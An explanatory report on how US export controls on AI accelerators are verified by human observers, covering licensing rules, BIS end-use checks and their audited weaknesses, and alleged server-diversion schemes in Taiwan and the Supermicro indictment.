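# Human observer networks for verifying the movement and end use of AI accelerators and other controlled hardware

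## What is controlled, how it travels and what an observer must establish

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep them from China. It has rewritten the rules several times. Such controls work only if somebody can find out where the chips went and who is running them, and much of that knowledge comes from people: government officers who visit foreign buyers, customs officers, inspectors whom manufacturers send to their customers, employees and journalists. Some proposed international agreements on AI would add resident inspectors. An observer network is a set of such people in several places whose reports somebody compares to establish where goods are and how their owners use them. They look for diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use other than the one declared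 or licensed.

### The accelerator and the server

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations behind AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and newer B300, and AMD's competing MI325X. Buyers almost always receive the chip mounted, either on a plug-in card about 27 centimetres long or on a flat module that bolts to a board with seven others. That board goes into an AI server, which is the unit that people usually ship, count and inspect.

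An inspector might be looking for a server like Nvidia's own DGX H200, which holds eight H200 chips. According to Nvidia's specification, it is about 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep. It weighs 130 kilograms, or 170 in its packaging, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of eight American homes. Prices vary with supply and order size, but an H200 has typically cost around $30,000 to $40,000 and a full server $300,000 or more. The newest systems are larger still. A liquid-cooled rack with 72 accelerators weighs well over a tonne and draws more than 100 kilowatts.

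These numbers are useful to an observer. Moving a server takes a pallet and a lift, and a few dozen servers will not run in a rented office suite, so a buyer whose only address is an office suite needs to explain where the servers will run. The modules, however, weigh little and a technician can remove them, so a chassis in a rack does not prove that it holds eight accelerators.

Serial numbers appear on the shipping carton, the chassis and each module. Each module also stores a number electronically, which software can read while the machine is running. Reading the carton label takes seconds, but that label is also the easiest to stick on something else. Reading a module label requires shutting down and opening the server, and reading the electronic number requires a login from the operator.

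Whether a chip is legally controlled depends on its performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a legal advisory from 2024, sets out the thresholds of October 2023. The top category covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers weaker chips that are still useful for training.

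### From the chip factory to the rack

Suppose a company in Southeast Asia orders one H200 server. The usual route has seven stages, and different people see the goods at each.

| Stage | Who can see the goods | What they can record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory and packaging plant, mostly in Taiwan | Plant staff, the designer's engineers | Who designed the chip, how many each batch yielded |
| Server assembly | Assembly workers, test engineers | Which modules went into which chassis, measured performance |
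| Distributor or reseller | Sales and compliance staff | Buyer's name, stated use and address (often on paper only) |
| Freight forwarder | Booking clerks, warehouse handlers | Weight, number of cartons, late changes of address |
| Airport or port | Customs officers, cargo handlers | The declaration, and the contents if they open a box |
| Warehouse near the destination | Storekeepers, visiting inspectors | Carton labels, length of stay, who collected the goods |
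| Data centre | Technicians, guards, repair engineers, inspectors | Serial numbers in the racks, power draw, later removals |

The assembler knows the most about the hardware but the least about where it will end up. Its list of which modules are in which chassis does not normally travel with the goods. A customs officer has a weight and a description, usually without serial numbers, and the technician who installs the server may not know about the licence. Each of them could truthfully report that nothing was wrong. A diversion shows up only when somebody compares two of these records, which are held by people working for different firms in different countries.

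This matters most in the middle of the route. Transshipment, or routing goods through a third country, is ordinary commerce, and a crate in a Singapore warehouse looks the same whether its next stop is lawful or not. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, links the latest US rules to alleged smuggling through intermediaries. In one such case, US authorities charged a founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others in March 2026 over servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment did not name the company, which said it was cooperating with the investigation.

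### Which exports need a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. As of December 2026, whether a shipment needs BIS's permission depends on the chip, the destination and the home country of the buyer's parent company. Since November, it can also depend on the buyer's customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to review applications to export the H200 to China and Macau under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and MI325X are below both limits, but the B300 is not. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not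 exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and that the recipient screens its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also provide a list of remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, and an independent laboratory must test the goods there before they leave. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States before it can go to China on these terms, which adds a stage to its route and another party that examines it.

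Chinese companies also buy through operations abroad. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether firms with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to obtain advanced chips that way. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that a licence is necessary wherever the buyer is located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. The requirement dated from November 2023. BIS did not order genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

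The newest control is an interim final rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until January. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers diversion risks. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Goods already in transit could proceed under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. BIS will decide applications case by case, and Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that BIS will consider how well each country runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates on enforcement. Mint reported that governments that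 tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a worse status under the US rules.

The Commerce Department has also loosened some controls. In July, it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers there without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

Under these rules, seeing a rack of H200 servers in Malaysia is not enough to establish a violation. The servers may belong to an American company, BIS may have licensed them, or they may have arrived before 19 November for a buyer with no Chinese parent. To find out, the observer needs the shipping date and the ownership chain, neither of which is written on the machine.

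### Four questions

Verification can be split into four questions: whether the item is the declared one, whether it is at the declared place, whether it has stayed there, and who uses it and for what. Visual inspection is less useful for each successive question, and even the first is hard to answer by sight.

To check that a shipment is the declared item, an inspector can count servers, recognise the chassis model and compare labels with the packing list. These checks will expose an empty rack or a consignment of the wrong product, but they don't measure performance. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market under the October 2023 limits, although Washington imposed a licence requirement on it in 2025. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, less than a sixth of the H200's, but both chips belong to the same family and come as modules for the same kind of eight-chip board.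 Telling them apart with confidence requires reading trustworthy markings or running the machine.

The January policy gives this job to the laboratory. The testers must be based in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the deal. They check the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts tests on a representative sample of a batch if the laboratory chooses the sample. The test is decent evidence about the batch on that day, but it cannot establish whether the crate that later arrives in Shanghai holds chips from the same batch. For that, the serial numbers have to match.

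**Is the hardware at the declared place?** Observers on site can answer this question best. A visitor with a list of serial numbers, access to the racks and permission to open a few machines can answer it in a day, at least for the servers examined. Photographs and video calls are weaker evidence because the operator chooses what the camera shows. Documents are weaker still, because a delivery receipt proves only that someone signed for a package.

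**Has it stayed there?** One visit cannot show whether a server has stayed in place. If an inspector finds it in January and a gap in the rack in July, it left at some point in those six months and could be anywhere. If it is there both times, it probably never moved, though nobody watched in between. Its size offers little protection, since two people with a lift and a van can remove a server in an afternoon. Observers need more frequent visits, somebody permanently on site, or records that accumulate between visits, such as repair logs, electricity bills and signals that give a chip's rough location. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Power figures could help a good deal, because a hall that should hold 100 busy H200 servers but draws a tenth of a megawatt is missing most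 of them or has them switched off.

An observer must establish who uses the hardware and for what, but a visual inspection cannot always show this. Remote rental is the clearest example. A company in Shenzhen can rent computing power from a data centre in Johor and train a model there over the internet, without moving any hardware. An inspector who visits during the training will find every serial number where it should be, and the racks will look and sound the same as if the customer were a Malaysian bank.

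For years this was not obviously a violation either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, recalls that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Under the November rule, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the D:5 countries or Macau. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a statute on remote access, apparently believing it needed one, so a legal challenge would not be surprising.

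Twelve million TPP is about 750 H200 chips, or some 95 servers drawing just under a megawatt at full load. That is about one-fiftieth of the power of a 50-megawatt data centre, and the capacity may be spread across several buildings. Linked data centres that work as a single pool count together, so the observer needs to know the total capacity that a class of customers rents across sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a second threshold, under which BIS also treats chips as being "for" a Chinese company when that company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The observer therefore also needs to know each remote user's share.

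Whether a licence is needed depends on the purpose of the work as well as the customer. Capacity that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in a web shop or posts in a feed, needs no licence if the supplier reports it to BIS. The exemption ends once the same servers generate text or images for the same customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in a foreign data centre for a year can come under a new licence requirement because the operator signed a new tenant.

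This would show up in contracts, payments, account records, logs of who ran which job, and company registers that link a customer to its parent. Even those records can fall short, because the rule also covers a customer with no Chinese owner that trains models for a Chinese company. The data centre's sales and operations staff are placed to notice who a customer is working for, and the rule relies heavily on them. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the operator cannot or will not supply enough, Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, while A&O Shearman describes a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, the exporter depends mainly on the operator to identify the customer, even though the operator is paid by that customer.

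## End-use checks by government officers abroad

A government can send someone to check in person rather than rely on the operator's word. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. A pre-licence check takes place while BIS is deciding on an application, mainly to find out whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, and the visitor asks to see the goods. Most of the visitors are export control officers, who are BIS staff based at US embassies and consulates.

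The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives a detailed public account of the procedure. It covers checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that concerned diversion to Russia and Belarus. The same steps apply to AI servers, though the failure rates may differ.

### How a check works

A check starts with analysts, whom BIS calls export compliance specialists, searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for transactions that look risky. They are supposed to follow an annual strategy document, but most of those the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One specialist looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. A five-year-old shipment of AI accelerators is a poor target because the chips have already done most of their useful work. None of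 the specialists had made a risk assessment for their region. They sifted millions of records largely by hand, in spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack.

Once a supervisor approves the target, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the air waybill, the invoice and perhaps a photograph of the product, but is not required to obtain any of them. The auditors' examples do not include a list of serial numbers, which would be the most useful document to bring when checking a server.

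Next, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer sets a date with the embassy's help. The buyer usually knows about the visit in advance. This is a weakness with AI servers, because people can empty or fill a rack in an afternoon. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged replica servers for a Commerce Department inspection.

At the site, the officer tries to find out whether the company is genuine, whether it received what it ordered, and whether it still has the goods, has used them up or has sent them on. BIS officials described these aims to Senate staff, according to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The officer can answer the first question in minutes if there is no company at the address. The other two require finding the goods and comparing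 them with the papers.

How thorough a check is depends on how much time the officers have. In countries that no resident officer covers, BIS sends a Sentinel team of two agents from the United States, who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six per working day, including travel time. At that pace, they can confirm that a company exists and that its racks contain servers, but they could open very few of the servers.

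The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the item as the licence and the rules require. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as a different user or location. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, because nobody cooperated, the business was not there or the goods were impossible to trace. A supervisor in the United States makes the final decision, often on little evidence. Of 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of those, but they could not find even the trip report for seven.

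After an unfavourable check, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. BIS may also send agents to ask the American exporter what it knew. After an unverified check, the specialist should put the company on the same watch list and may nominate it for the public Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to ship to a company on that list, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence.

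The Entity List is harsher because exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it, and BIS often refuses. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decide who is listed. In October 2024, BIS added 26 companies and people, some of them for evading end-use checks, Export Compliance Daily reported.

The auditors found that much of this follow-up did not happen. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, specialists added the company to the watch list promptly in 26 cases, more than a year late in 23 and never in 15. They made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked. None of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing on the Unverified List, and only eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. One company had not answered BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly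 based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

This seems to me the most damaging part of the audit.

A buyer may lose nothing by refusing to admit the officer, and in that case a buyer with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

### Host-government consent

Export control officers have no police powers in the countries where they work. They can enter a data centre only with the owner's permission and, in many countries, the government's as well. An uncooperative government could once easily protect its companies by blocking visits, since BIS could hardly blame a buyer for its government's refusal.

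BIS changed its policy on delayed checks on 7 October 2022, the day it announced its first broad controls on AI chips. If a host government's inaction delays a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government still prevents the check for another 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. This penalizes the company for its government's refusal, which gives it a reason to lobby for the visit.

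China was the main test of the new policy. Under a 2004 understanding, US officials request visits through China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges them and sends its own officials along. US officers therefore cannot arrive unannounced, and an employee who knows that servers have left the building would have to say so in front of a Chinese official. Checks in China had largely stalled by 2022. BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List on the day of the new policy, and by December the ministry had allowed enough visits for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese companies. Russia continued to block checks, and BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List.

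So the threat can get officers into a site, at least where the company values its access to American goods. It doesn't remove the escort or the advance notice. It also depends on BIS carrying it out, and the auditors' figures on follow-up are not encouraging.

### Two empty addresses

An officer can sometimes expose a false buyer just by visiting its address. The Justice Department described such a visit in a criminal complaint, made public in August 2025, against two people connected with ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. Prosecutors alleged that they had exported accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, to China without licences, by way of Singapore and Malaysia. A 2023 invoice for more than $28 million named a customer in Singapore. According to the complaint, a US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at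 the address given.

The visit cast doubt on the declared end user but could not show where the chips had gone. Prosecutors relied on other records for that, including payments to ALX from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the freight companies that received the goods. The visit also came too late to stop the sale. Sales of these chips to a genuine Singapore buyer did not need a licence in 2023, so BIS had no application that might have prompted an earlier check.

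BIS did have an application in the case of New Matrix, a Chinese company that it cleared in 2026 to assemble H200 chips into servers. The New York Times visited the company's listed address in Beijing and found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The firm was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. The Business Times, which carried the story as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), adds that New Matrix was 17 months old and that its owners had ties to a private equity fund on a US trade blacklist. Two analysts said they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

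This was the second such discovery, after the New York Times found an empty office in September at another approved assembler, Maginfra, according to a Russian-language summary, The Insider's *NYT*. BIS responded that it reviews all applications thoroughly, and Nvidia said that the sales support American jobs. About two dozen Chinese companies have received approval. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* notes that these two are not the final users. They would build servers for customers whose identity is unclear.

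A company with an empty office may still be real, since a young firm can register one address and work at another. But the reporters did roughly what an officer would do at the start of a pre-licence check when they went to the address, read the directory and asked the manager. BIS's reply does not make clear whether anyone from the US government had done the same. If nobody had, the government skipped a check that would have taken little effort. The check is particularly important for an assembler, because its staff will decide which chips go into which server and where the server goes next.

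### How often a check turns something up

In the two years that the inspector general examined, BIS made 676 checks that it recorded as primarily about Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 of them favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS argues that the checks are effective because almost 20% were not favourable. That reading is generous, because officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6% of cases and could not tell in another 14%. BIS told the Senate staff that about a quarter of all its checks come out unfavourable or unverified.

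BIS chooses transactions that look suspicious, so neither rate measures how common diversion is. A high rate could mean that diversion is common or that the specialists choose well. It is also unclear how many favourable ratings were wrong. To measure that, BIS would need to revisit some of the buyers who passed, preferably without advance notice.

The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a summary of the department's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the fiscal 2025 share at just under a third or lower. The fair comparison is with BIS's combined 20 to 25%, because State's unfavourable category includes cases in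 which officials could not confirm the facts. State also selects cases for risk, so the remaining gap may only reflect different targeting.

Under Blue Lantern, the State Department makes some checks before it issues a licence, some after delivery, and some after it has issued the licence but before the goods leave. Checks at this middle stage would be useful for AI servers because the buyer, the quantity and the route are usually settled by then, and the government can still stop the shipment.

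### The number of checks and what to compare it with

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,033 end-use checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in fiscal 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* and *Annual Report to Congress* provide the figures for the next two years.

| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Countries |
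|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | not stated |
| 2023 | 1,509 | not stated |
| 2024 | more than 1,440 | 60 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 |

Of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, only 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers made about 88% of all the checks. BIS does not break the figures down by product, so they do not show how many checks concerned AI servers.

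The programme relies heavily on visits after delivery, which limits what it can do. A pre-licence check can stop a bad sale, while a post-shipment verification can at best reveal one and make the next sale harder. That may be good enough for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, but an AI server can be in another country within days.

BIS also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. Its checks equal about 6% of that number, but this is not the share of licensed exports that it checks. The two counts cover periods that differ by three months, and some applications are refused, so nothing ships. A single licence can cover many shipments, and a specialist may choose to check one from years ago. Many checks concern goods that were exported without a licence, as in the ALX case. Only the 54 pre-licence checks relate directly to applications, at about one for every 565,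 and even these two counts cover different periods.

The inspector general instead compared checks with all items exported, and criticised BIS for checking less than 1% of them. BIS objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that goods such as grain don't need to be checked for diversion to the Russian army. BIS is right, and a better denominator would be the number of high-risk shipments or, for this report, the number of AI server consignments to places where diversion is likely. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a statement of the bureau's goals, includes increasing the number of checks by September 2025.

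### Where the officers are

The budget request, from 2025, lists 12 officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. If the number stayed at 12 throughout fiscal 2025, they averaged about 135 checks each, or two to three a week, on top of their work with foreign governments and companies.

Singapore is the only one of these posts in Southeast Asia. The 12 officers were spread across ten cities, so Singapore can have had at most three. They would also have to cover Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, all of which BIS considers diversion risks. An officer in Singapore can drive to the data centres in Johor in an hour or two, but not to Bangkok or Jakarta.

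Checks are less frequent in countries outside every officer's area. BIS officials told the Senate staff that they could do checks there only every two to three years. BIS had no separate budget for Sentinel trips and paid for them with whatever money it could spare.

The administration asked Congress for $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, up from $191 million in 2024. Of the 226 new enforcement positions in the request, 193 were for investigators in the United States and 18 were for officers abroad, which would raise the number overseas to 30. A bill in Congress would require at least 20, according to a summary on congress.wiki (2025). Congress has since provided money specifically for more officers, according to the inspector general's audit of May 2026, and BIS reports a major increase in enforcement staff this year. Turning this money into visits takes time, because a new officer needs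 training, a post at an embassy and the host country's agreement.

### More officers or better data

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff, working under the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, argued in 2024 that lack of money was limiting the checks. Their best example is the Caucasus. Exports from four large American chipmakers to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, and public reporting had identified companies there and in Georgia that helped Russia obtain chips. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia. BIS officials told the staff that they could and would make many more checks if they could hire more officers. (The subcommittee counted 1,304 Russia-related checks in those two years, against the inspector general's 676, probably because it included checks for which Russia was not the primary concern.)

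Language is another constraint. A former official told staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

The inspector general puts more weight on choosing the right targets. More officers will not help much if specialists send them to the wrong buildings. BIS's core computer systems date from 2006. The Senate staff asked for a demonstration and found that some searches fail if the user types "Inc." where the record has "Incorporated". Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2022 that BIS staff spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. BIS officials estimated that new systems and the people to run them would cost $25 million a year for four years. GAO also criticises BIS for having no long-term workforce plan, which leaves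 it unable to show how many people it needs for either checks or targeting.

David Peters, who heads BIS's enforcement arm, has pointed out that the arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. This is a reasonable argument for enforcement in general but a weak one for end-use checks. About half of the penalties came from a single settlement with the design-software company Cadence, and the total is little help in predicting what an additional officer in Singapore would find.

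The case for more officers is probably stronger for AI servers than it was for the chips in Russian weapons. Those chips are cheap and travel by the million through many distributors, so most of the work is finding the right shipment. AI servers are expensive, and large orders come from a much smaller group of buyers. An analyst with the manufacturers' sales records could list the biggest consignments to Southeast Asia without a new computer system. Officers would then have to visit them with the serial numbers and enough time to open a few machines, and return some months later.

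## Inspections by the seller's own staff

Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers have things that export control officers lack: assembly records, technicians who routinely open these machines, and the power to hold back a shipment until the buyer allows an inspection. But the companies also make money on every sale they approve. Two criminal cases from 2026, one in Taiwan and one in New York, show how these inspections work and how people allegedly got around them.

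### What a buyer has to sign and show

Nvidia mostly sells its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell servers to the final users, often through distributors. Nvidia and the server makers therefore share the vetting. Nvidia has said that these partners "help us ensure" that sales comply with US rules, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

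In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, described the rules for buying Supermicro servers with B300 chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). They said the buyer must be on Nvidia's whitelist of approved customers and may not resell the servers. It must also supply documents on the end user and end use, which Nvidia and Supermicro both verify. If it orders more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies must also visit the site and verify the intended use.

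Eight servers hold 64 accelerators and cost roughly $4 million, so a buyer can get a fair amount of computing power without a visit. A buyer can also stay under the threshold by splitting a larger purchase into small orders, unless the sellers add up all of a customer's orders, including those placed through different distributors.

Everything short of the visit is paperwork. A no-resale term gives the seller a claim for breach of contract, which is worth little once the goods are in China and the buyer has no other assets. An approved-customer list works only if the sales department respects it. More than $800 million of technology with Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, after Nvidia says it had blocked the firm, according to a New York Times examination that ran as The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. (Nvidia says it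 is cooperating with a US investigation into Megaspeed.)

In the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the company checked where customers were incorporated, who was backing them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough power to run the chips they bought. Allen, who took notes, told the Times that the executives claimed this vetting made smuggling impossible.

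Checking a buyer's power supply is sensible because a few megawatts of electricity are much harder to fake than an end use. Yet this check allegedly failed in both criminal cases.

Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro appears to have disclosed how it pays the people who visit buyers. Technology salespeople commonly earn part of their income from commissions or bonuses, and if that is true here, some of the inspectors lose money when a site fails inspection. The technicians' pay may not depend on a particular order, although their employer's revenue does. An Nvidia spokesperson said in August that its employees have "every incentive to work diligently with customers to ensure compliance".

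### The Keelung case: 130 servers and nowhere to put them

On 24 August 2026, the Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people over the export of B300 servers to China. Eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth faces separate charges over money that allegedly left a distributor through false invoices. No court has ruled on the charges yet, and what follows is the prosecutors' account.

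The case began in February 2025, when two men surnamed Chen, who ran the Taiwanese server seller Flying Tiger Technology, set out to resell AI servers at a profit. They had somehow got their company onto Nvidia's whitelist. Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, and declared that it would run them itself in Taiwan. Because Albatron, a listed company, was the intermediary, Supermicro never examined where Flying Tiger's money came from, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on the trade newspaper Digitimes.

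An order of this size required a site inspection. Flying Tiger said that it would house the machines at a data centre belonging to Chief Telecom, a company that rents out server space, but it had a price quotation instead of a lease. The inspectors visited in September 2025 and found that the data centre was operating but did not have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 of these servers. Nobody raised the problem. An Nvidia distribution manager surnamed Chang then emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

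Some of the visitors may not have understood what they were looking at. According to TNW (2026), prosecutors say that Chang and one of the Supermicro employees brought "unsuspecting" colleagues along and hid from them that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. This is plausible because a visitor to a shared data centre sees full racks and hears fans, all of which may belong to other tenants.

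Supermicro released the servers in three batches of 2, 64 and 64. The original buyer could not pay, so the head of Albatron allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer after the first two servers had arrived, and the head of a trading company found another for the second batch. One of Supermicro's two sales managers allegedly knew that the sale was illegal and agreed to share the proceeds with the other manager.

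| Servers | Alleged route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Directly to China, in January 2026 | Reached Chinese buyers |
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Reached Chinese buyers |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Reached Chinese buyers |
| 56 | Declared for Japan | Stopped in Taiwan |

Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds from the 74 servers at more than $21.2 million, or roughly $286,000 per server. The scheme needed the silence of only a few people, so each could have been paid a large sum.

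*Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Taiwanese customs officers intercepted the last 56 servers and asked for the export permit that Taiwan requires for strategic high-tech goods. The defendants applied for one and allegedly supported the application with fake copies of Supermicro's website, but the servers never left Taiwan. It isn't clear why customs questioned this shipment and not the eight servers that had already gone to Japan.

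The customs officers probably knew far less about B300 servers than the people who had visited Chief Telecom, but they had no stake in the sale, and they asked for a document the exporter did not have.

The inspectors had ample reason for suspicion before the first server left Supermicro. Flying Tiger, whose business was selling servers, claimed to be the end user of 130 of them, under terms that forbade resale. It had a quotation where a real tenant would have a lease. The electricity requirement was the decisive sign. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts, plus cooling. Asking how many kilowatts Flying Tiger had contracted for would have exposed the problem. The answer would have had to come in writing from Chief Telecom's management, because prosecutors have also charged one of Chief Telecom's project managers.

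Releasing the servers in batches allowed a second check. Anybody who had gone back to Chief Telecom to look for the first 66 servers before the next 64 were released would not have found them, since the site could not have run them. That visit would have stopped the release of the third batch even if all the initial documents had been perfect forgeries.

Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four defendants. One is the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Bloomberg could not reach him. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Taiwan has not accused the company itself of wrongdoing. Supermicro said it was not a target of the investigation and that its cooperation had led to the arrest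 of its two former employees. Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, TNW reports.

### The Supermicro case: replicas in a warehouse

The New York case, United States v. Liaw, is far larger and involves more senior people at the company. The indictment, made public on 19 March 2026, charged three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (not the Nvidia manager in the Keelung case) was a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

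In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. They say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. By their account, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

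As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. TNW's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports prosecutors' claim that a company auditor who should have been at an inspection was once enjoying himself elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

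The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas for an audit in August 2025. They had staged thousands of these non-working copies of Supermicro's servers where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones, which were already in China. In December they reused some of the replicas for a post-shipment verification by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that visit. They removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, put them on the replicas and the boxes, and repacked the replicas. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment.

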